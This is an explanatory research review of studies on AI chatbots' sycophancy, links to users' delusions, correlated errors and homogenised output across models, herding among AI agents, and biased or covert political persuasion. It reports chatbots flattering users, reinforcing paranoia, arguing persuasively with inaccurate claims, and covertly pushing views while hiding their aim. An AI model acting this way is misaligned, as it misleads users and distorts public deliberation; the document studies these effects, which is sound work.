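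*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political beliefs, with 3,285 people, four topics and four models. In the design that Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* describes, participants first said how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were, then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots told to validate users made them more extreme in their views and more certain of them. Users also rated themselves higher on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

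Conlon and Schwardmann's study complements Cheng's by including ordinary chatbots and a control group. They report that the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes, and that versions instructed to agree or disagree shifted them only in some cases. The harmful effect therefore seems to require more flattery than a typical model gives, at least in a short conversation about politics. Particle.news reports that disagreeable chatbots didn't make people's views less extreme, and that people enjoyed them less. However, other researchers have used conversations with AI to weaken belief in conspiracy theories.

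Rathje and colleagues also concluded that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI", as quoted in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. If people can't see the flattery, they are closer to Chandra's naive user than to the informed one. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest the opposite for practical decisions. One possible reason is that people judge advice more critically when a bad decision costs them money than when the advice concerns their character or politics, but no experiment has compared these situations directly.

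### Reports of delusions

Some users have developed bizarre beliefs over days or weeks of conversation, much longer than any of these experiments lasted. Chandra and colleagues describe an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work and came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine. Other users thought they had made a major mathematical discovery. By late 2025, a group called the Human Line Project had collected almost 300 such cases, and press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

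Cases like these show that a chatbot can be closely involved in a delusion, but not how often it causes one. Some people develop delusions without any AI, so among hundreds of millions of users, some would become delusional even if chatbots had no effect on them. People who are becoming ill may also talk to chatbots more because they are isolated or sleepless. The accountant's ketamine use is another possible cause. The 300 cases don't give a rate either, since nobody knows how many others went unreported.

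Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. When the user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it, the conversation contains a stronger version of the suspicion, which then shapes the chatbot's next reply. The researchers expect the danger to be greatest for people with psychosis, who tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, and for people with few friends to contradict them. Two of the researchers have seen similar patterns in patients at British mental health clinics.

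Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a chatbot's replies can become more paranoid in response to a user's, but a language model playing a paranoid person is weak evidence about real people. The researchers had also told the chatbot which attitude to take, in some cases a paranoid one. They acknowledge that the simulations provide little evidence about human thinking and that it is hard to infer causes from the reported cases.

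Figures from real use have similar limits. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that more than 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 0.1 to 0.2% of users if ChatGPT has 700 million to a billion a week. The estimate measures how many people bring such thoughts to the chatbot, and some of them may get help from it. Particle.news reports that researchers consider the risk in each chat low but think it adds up to a lot of harm across all users. But transcripts alone can't show what those users would have believed or done without the chatbot.

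Longer experiments could separate cause from correlation if they randomly assigned how much people use a chatbot or how agreeable it is. Hopkins and colleagues describe a four-week trial with 981 participants, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that no one has established a direct causal link between chatbots and the reported deaths. They also cite two reviews of randomised trials in which chatbots designed for therapy seemed to reduce depression and anxiety, which suggests that the effect on a vulnerable person depends heavily on the chatbot's design.

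## What happens when many people rely on the same few models?

An error that one person picks up from an AI does limited harm to a group if the other members make different errors. When many people estimate something, their average is often more accurate than the typical member's estimate. The usual explanation, given in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), is that people's errors are partly independent, so averaging cancels much of the error but keeps the information people share. If everyone consults the same model, their errors may become too similar to cancel.

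### Why errors need to differ

Suppose that n people each estimate something, that their errors have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If the errors in n people's estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but doesn't change ρ. With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 0.2008σ², so the group is about as informative as five independent people. In general, the group is as informative as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent people.

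Suppose 1,000 people value a house and each is typically wrong by $50,000. If their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by about $1,600. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, it will typically be wrong by about $22,400. A bias they all share doesn't average out. If they have all seen the same inflated asking price and it raises each valuation by $30,000, it also raises the average by $30,000, however many people you ask.

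A group can still gain from a shared AI if each member becomes much more accurate. If the AI reduces each person's typical error to $20,000 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.8, the group's average will be wrong by about $17,900. That is better than $22,400, even though the 1,000 people are now equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

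People could keep their errors varied by using different models, but only if the models' errors differ. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across the questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 if the answers came from the same model and 0.59 if they came from different models. By the formula above, thirty answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones if they all come from one model and 1.65 if each comes from a different model.

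In tests of 15 models, averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of copies of those same models, but no combination beat the most accurate model. Letting copies of a model debate removed 93% of their disagreement but almost none of their shared error. The models were fairly small and had reasoning switched off, so the figures may differ for leading models.

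Discussion seems to work better for people. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) cites several experiments in which people discussed a question in small groups, and the average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average from a large crowd whose members answered independently. So a group doesn't always become less accurate when its members influence each other.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are more plausible. That would affect people too,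 but the study includes no comparable figure for them.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research on different questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction if it happens.

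Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. When models share errors, an applicant whom one model underrates is less likely to be judged fairly by another. Being rejected everywhere isn't necessarily unfair, though, because 20 firms with perfect judgement would all reject the same 75% for the same job.

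### Do people who use AI produce more similar work?

Models also give similar answers to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical answers scoring 1 and answers to unrelated requests scoring 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river. Training on people's preferences, which can make a single model repetitive, may also push different models towards the same answers.

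Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of repetition. But Jiang's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested, although 80.5% of the answers from their 15 newer models did mention a river.

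Neither study asked people to write metaphors. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' responses were much more alike than people's. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbots matched or exceeded people on individual tasks, so testing one answer at a time would have missed this similarity.

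A 2024 study by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser suggested that people don't change models' output enough to offset its repetitiveness. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that in this study, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group less varied. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment in which people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without AI was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people with ChatGPT overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy a "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

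Users may not notice this loss of variety, which researchers call homogenisation. In another study that Youngblood and colleagues review, each person's ideas were about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but ideas across the whole group were more alike with ChatGPT.

Similar wording doesn't always mean similar ideas, however. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) measured wording and approach separately in 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 online competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of the code became more alike within each competition, but the approaches did not. Many of the programs contain a seed, an arbitrary number that makes random results repeatable. Programmers already liked to use 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, and by May 2026 it appeared in 91.9% of the programs with a seed.

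Burtch's explanation is that people choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI, so only the details converge. If so, methods could converge too as people delegate more. Approaches were somewhat more alike in competitions with more AI-written code, which is weak evidence for this. Competitors also have an unusually strong reason to try something different, because they want to win.

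People who use AI may also choose more similar subjects. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites Hao and colleagues, who found that AI raised individual scientists' output and citations three- to fivefold while narrowing the range of topics scientists studied. But growing similarity isn't always due to AI. Professional players of the board game Go now use a narrower range of openings than in the early 1980s, and Youngblood and colleagues point out that the narrowing began before AI could beat them.

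### Herding among AI agents

Errors can also become correlated because people or models see each other's choices. In a 2006 experiment called Music Lab, people could listen to and download 48 unfamiliar songs. Some saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Seeing these counts made the most popular songs even more popular, and made it harder to predict which songs would become popular.

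Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated this with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of agents chose independently. Eight groups also saw how many recommendations each song had, and another eight saw the songs sorted by that number.

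An early lead tends to grow in this set-up, because agents can recommend only songs they have picked, and they are more likely to pick songs that others have recommended. For all 13 models, when the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. On average, the models' recommendations differed from independent choices about four times as much as people's downloads had in Music Lab. When the agents saw the numbers on an unsorted list, the difference was about nine times as large.

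People also tended to correct their early mistakes. In 15 of Music Lab's 16 groups with visible download counts, later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones had. The models showed no consistent improvement. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the list was sorted, but a model that herded less didn't necessarily have groups that recovered from early mistakes.

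The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to music while the models read lyrics. Every group of agents also ran on a single model, so a group with several models, or with people in it, might behave differently.

### Mixed groups of people and models

Hashemi and colleagues cite research suggesting that groups mixing people and models can stay more varied than groups of models alone. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged participants in a five-by-five grid, where each chose a neighbour's story and rewrote it. All the stories began as the same tale about a man called John, whose cat was playing with his lost key. After 25 rounds, people were still writing about John and his key, while GPT-4o's stories had drifted towards dreams and outer space.

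The AI-only network's stories were the most varied at first but became less varied over time. The mixed network's stories became more varied and ended up ahead, apparently because the models added new ideas and the people kept parts of the old ones. The researchers measured variety by how many words the stories shared, so some of the difference may be in vocabulary. They also had enough participants for only one network of each kind.

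A larger version, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, had 1,363 people and 7,865 bots. Mixed networks again produced the most varied stories, and people in them wrote more varied stories than people in human-only networks. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, gave part of the same benefit.

Opinions may behave differently from stories. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of grid to pass on statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants picked the statement they thought the group would most likely accept, then revised it. After eight rounds, the variance of opinion was 0.45 among people, 0.36 on average among copies of the model Grok, and 0.20 in the mixed network. Statements denying the link had disappeared from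 the mixed network.

Gaubert and colleagues describe the low variance as low polarisation, but it also means one side's view was lost. They ran the human and mixed networks only once each, and the AI-only results varied enough between runs that the differences could be due to chance. Asking participants to guess what the group would accept also encourages agreement. When Grok gave its own opinion instead, the variance was 0.57.

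### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that reliance on AI could make false beliefs permanent. Models learn from what people write, people adopt some of the models' beliefs, and developers train new models on what those people write next. People and models each treat the other's agreement as independent support, although it partly reflects their own earlier views. Eventually, a shared belief could become so firm that contrary evidence has no effect.

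In their mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors, and combines them with the AI's estimate. The AI bases its estimate on everyone else's. λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Evidence that travels from the AI to the people and back returns multiplied by

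(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, this is 0.25, so each echo of old evidence is weaker than the last. New measurements eventually outweigh the echoes, and everyone approaches the truth. With weights of 0.2, it is 4. The echoes quadruple on each trip while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so random errors in the early measurements are never corrected. Lock-in occurs whenever the result is above 1, which for 100 people happens once the weights are slightly above 0.1.

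The threshold is this low because the AI treats each extra person as extra evidence. If it instead averaged people's confidence, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the formula would reduce to λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own, however many people there were. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

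They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy that summarised their beliefs. On all four topics, the group moved towards one extreme. This may overstate the effect on people, because the copies received no new evidence and Hashemi's results suggest that models, especially less capable ones, herd more than people do.

### Do the data show a feedback loop?

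Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with real users from a website that offered access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Over the year, this variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. If the new version had absorbed users' beliefs and was feeding them back, variety should start to fall faster after the switch. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times, although some other measures gave a different result for one of the dates. When they followed the most active users and allowed for differences between them, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

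These results fit the hypothesis but don't show that a feedback loop was the cause. A new version can change what people ask even if it has learned nothing from its users. Other events could also have changed the trend, and three dates are too few to rule this out. The study didn't measure whether the models' beliefs had moved towards their users', or whether users' beliefs had become firmer or less accurate. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why variety fell.

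Spiro examined a human crowd's forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions and, after allowing for movement towards the true outcome, found no detectable shift towards the models' predictions following ChatGPT's release. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the later forecasts were made just over two months after the release. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters, who may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

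### What could restore variety?

Competition between models helps to the extent that their biases differ. For example, a Claude model could have caught the mistakes that GPT-5.6 Sol made in the search experiment after a user made a wrong suggestion. A second model would help less with errors that most models share.

Personalised models could keep people's views different. In Qiu's formula, N − 1 equals 1 for one person with a private model, so lock-in requires λ₁λ₂ to be above 1, which is much more trust than a large group needs. However, sycophantic chatbots that return users' opinions with added confidence could reach that level, producing many separate fixed beliefs instead of one shared belief. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) treats personalisation as a separate choice from whether users' writing affects the model's later behaviour. A developer could therefore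 weaken the loop in a shared model by training it less on text that users wrote with its help.

Users also disagree with each other and bring different problems to the same model. Qiu's formula leaves this out by assuming that people never talk to each other and all want to know the same number. Qiu and colleagues suggest that variety rose in some of their data because people were finding more uses for the models.

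New evidence can correct both people and models. People can eventually compare a forecast with what happened, and developers can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, regardless of what users believe. Moral and political beliefs rarely get such a clear test, so they may be easier to lock in. Even good evidence helps only if people look where it is, and the doctors who trusted an AI's meaningless labels mostly did not.

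## How could biased AI affect public deliberation?

People depend largely on discussion to correct their political and moral beliefs. They look up information, write down what they think, read summaries of what others think, and try to change each other's minds. AI models now take part in all of these activities, and a different bias matters in each.

### Finding information

When someone asks a chatbot about a political issue, the main risk is that the answer will favour one side through what it includes, leaves out or emphasises. This slant can be blatant, as in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball.

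In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler kind of bias. They built their own chatbot with web search and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for several months. In one week, they paid participants to discuss social media with it. The chatbot gave some participants a balanced account of social media's pros and cons, and gave others a more positive one.

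The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Three weeks later, the difference was still 0.10. The effect is small, but it came from a single task and lasted longer than most experiments on biased AI can measure.

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics while chatting freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. Those who used a biased model tended to move towards its position, even when it opposed their own politics. Unfamiliar topics probably make this easier, since people have few opinions or facts of their own to compare with what the model tells them.

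### What counts as politically neutral?

The researchers in these experiments created the slant themselves, so they knew which way each model leaned. Measuring the slant of an ordinary model is much harder, because people disagree about what counts as neutral. For example, if 80% of one party's voters, 30% of the other party's and 60% of the whole public support a policy, a model that supports it agrees with most of the public but also takes one party's side.

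Expert opinion is another possible standard, but experts may agree with one party more often than the other. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* tested whether ChatGPT could talk people out of economic misconceptions, defined as views that conflict with the consensus among academic economists. A model that always sided with economists would be accurate by this standard but would still look biased to a party whose voters mostly reject the consensus. The experiment found that a model persuades people less when they think it is biased against their party.

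Measured slant also depends on the form of the question. Researchers often give a model a political questionnaire with fixed answers, but in Huang's moral dilemmas, a model's choice between "yes" and "no" could depend on the words and their order. A model might also pick one side's answers and still describe both sides fairly when a user asks about the issue. A claim that a model leans left or right therefore means little unless it comes with the standard and the method.

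### Drafting opinions

Many people now write with an AI assistant that suggests how to continue. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to argue for one side. This group was twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI, according to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*.

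People who had used the assistant were more likely to express the opinion it suggested, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. The survey result is more important because writers can accept a suggestion without agreeing with it.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote, using an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift in participants' views at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, and says it occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and noticed neither the bias nor the change in their views. Warnings about possible bias made no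 meaningful difference.

A suggestion can influence even someone who rejects it, by changing what they think about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with AI spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more effort judging and developing the AI's. Someone who would have begun with a memory of a court case may instead spend that time judging the assistant's point about deterrence. This might also explain why warnings fail, since a warned writer still starts from the assistant's ideas.

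Both teams measured attitudes right after the writing task, so it isn't clear how long the change lasts. They also used deliberately one-sided assistants. An ordinary assistant may have no consistent position on the death penalty, but it can still change what people contribute to a debate.

In the United States, federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules and must respond to significant ones. *DOCKET* (2026) compared the claims that language models make about such rules with those in real comments. About 60% of the models' claims were procedural, compared with 16% of people's, and only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. If workers let a model write their comments, the agency may get more arguments about its legal procedures and fewer accounts of what happens on the factory floor, which is harder for the agency to find out by itself.

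### Summarising what people said

A large consultation can attract more comments than officials have time to read, so a comment's influence may depend on how it is summarised. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models as summarisers. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and asked people to rate how well AI summaries represented their own views. They used these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

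To find out how well models represent minority views, they collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They also asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model was worse at representing those who said yes than the other participants. The gap was up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. On the five-point scale the human raters used, 0.08 is roughly two thirds of a point.

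The researchers then defined minority opinions by their unusual content instead. Most models represented these less well too, with average gaps of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had gaps of 0.001 to 0.002.

The two definitions mostly applied to different people. One participant felt alone in being unsure about tariffs, although many others had written something similar. Another argued that tariffs help restart conversations about race, and didn't realize that this view was rare.

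The paper's introduction lists order bias among the models' weaknesses, but its results show no meaningful effect of the order of the opinions. This is consistent with Xiao and Yu's search experiments, in which order hardly mattered once every relevant document was in the prompt. Order might matter again in a consultation too large for one prompt, because someone has to decide which comments the model reads together.

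These gaps are modest, and the judge model measures them imperfectly. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. An agency that asks a second chatbot whether a summary is fair is therefore relying on a weak check. The study also didn't include human-written summaries, which may neglect minority views just as much.

A short summary can reasonably give a rare opinion less space, but a rare comment may be as useful as a common one. If one commenter in 500 points out that a planned footbridge has no ramp, the planners need to know.

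### Helping groups agree

AI can also give minorities a better hearing. The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might endorse, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the statements that do best. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the language model revises it.

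The 5,734 people in the experiments, all in the United Kingdom, preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Afterwards, the participants' own views were often closer together. The successful statements followed the majority but also included the dissenters' points. The researchers got similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

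A 56% preference is only slightly above even, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. But hiring a trained mediator for every group of five would be expensive, so an AI that only matches an amateur could still be useful.

The Habermas Machine is optimized for approval, as models trained with RLHF are, but it doesn't simply flatter people, probably because it needs approval from people who disagree. A chatbot can tell one user she is right without losing anyone else's approval, while a group statement that flatters her will lose her opponents' support. The need for broad support protects the group only from errors that its members don't share. If all five members believe the same false statistic, a statement that repeats it may still win strong approval, and their growing agreement will look like progress.

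An AI writing assistant can affect a debate without pushing it in one direction, at least when its designers aim for that. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither side's policy positions changed.

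### Arguing with voters

People can also use chatbots to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, in which 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the model argued for it.

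Conversations with one version of GPT-4o shifted people's views by nearly 12 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up to an earlier part of the study, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect more, from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6.

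Persuasive models were also less accurate. For the GPT-4o version that moved people by 12 points, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to use facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move people by about 16 points and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% for the average system in the study.

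The falsehoods don't seem to make the arguments more persuasive. A Llama model told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of true ones when pushed to produce many facts. If so, a model could leave out the false claims without becoming much less persuasive, but training it only to persuade wouldn't push it to do so.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to a chatbot that supported one candidate in an upcoming election. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him,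 according to Science in Poland. These effects are about four times as large as those of traditional political advertising. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland.

The chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai write that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models have instructions to be truthful. This difference in accuracy could come from the models' training text, the arguments available for each candidate or the standard used to check the claims, so it does not directly measure the models' own slant.

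AI is also more persuasive than skilled people, mainly because it writes faster. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), models beat elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

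Since August 2026, European Union law has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but this disclosure alone may not make them less persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested an AI label on 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot promoting a policy. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 with it. The label probably made little difference because nearly everyone already knew the chatbot was an AI. The effect fell to 6.3 points among participants who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

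### Conspiracy theories

The same persuasive power can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect hadn't faded two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional or social needs and hardly respond to evidence. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

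The same researchers later tried to find out why it works in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points out of 100. It worked about as well when they halved the length of the AI's replies, presented the conversation as a debate or told people that the AI would try to change their minds. When they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The comparisons could detect only large differences, so some of the other changes may have had small effects.

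In a second experiment, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 points after a chat about something else, such as cats and dogs. A single message tailored to the person's reasons for believing it lowered belief by 11.8 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from relevant evidence, which a person who knew enough about the theory could also provide.

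Disclosing the AI's aim halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study but had no clear effect in this one, so the results look inconsistent. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned that the chatbot worked for a campaign and had been instructed to hide its purpose, which is a better reason for distrust than an open attempt to persuade them.

AI can also promote conspiracy theories, which is a more serious problem. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. The figures are changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

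| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two experiments, the truth had no clear advantage on average. People even rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, as the standard model misled people just as readily.

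Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the share of its claims for the theories that were clearly false from 23% to 6%. Its arguments for the theories lost most of their effect, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. This instruction protects people only if whoever controls the model wants it to be accurate. Developers can also build a model to refuse, and the newer GPT-5.2 almost always declined to promote the theories.

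### From experiments to real publics

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to have a political conversation with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues designed their main experiment to test what happens when people use one as they like. After 3,160 people had used a chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into groups. Whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of it. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

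The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034). If the policy had been on a ballot, the researchers estimate that the conversation would have changed the vote by 21 percentage points. Their estimate for the covert persuasion was about 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason is that the chatbot had few opportunities. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But lack of exposure can't explain the whole difference. The covert instructions raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those people was about

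0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much weaker than a full argument.

People whose chatbot covertly tried to persuade them also rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people, but it would also lose more users and be easier to catch.

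The study tested a deliberately restrained chatbot on one issue, and its participants knew they were in an experiment. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions. Still, the study is the best evidence on covert persuasion in everyday use, and it suggests that laboratory results greatly overstate the danger of such persuasion.

The total effect on an election depends on how many voters have such conversations. If a chatbot moves people by 4 points and 5% of voters talk to it about the election, the average voter moves by 0.2 points. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues cite. The share of users who discuss the subject could be higher, since at that rate someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign would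 have about one on it.

Outside experiments, voters also choose which chatbots they talk to. Smithsonian magazine reports that Lin's participants became more attached to their candidate after talking to a chatbot that agreed with them. If people mostly pick chatbots that share their politics, their opinions may grow stronger and few may switch sides, much as happens with sycophantic chatbots.

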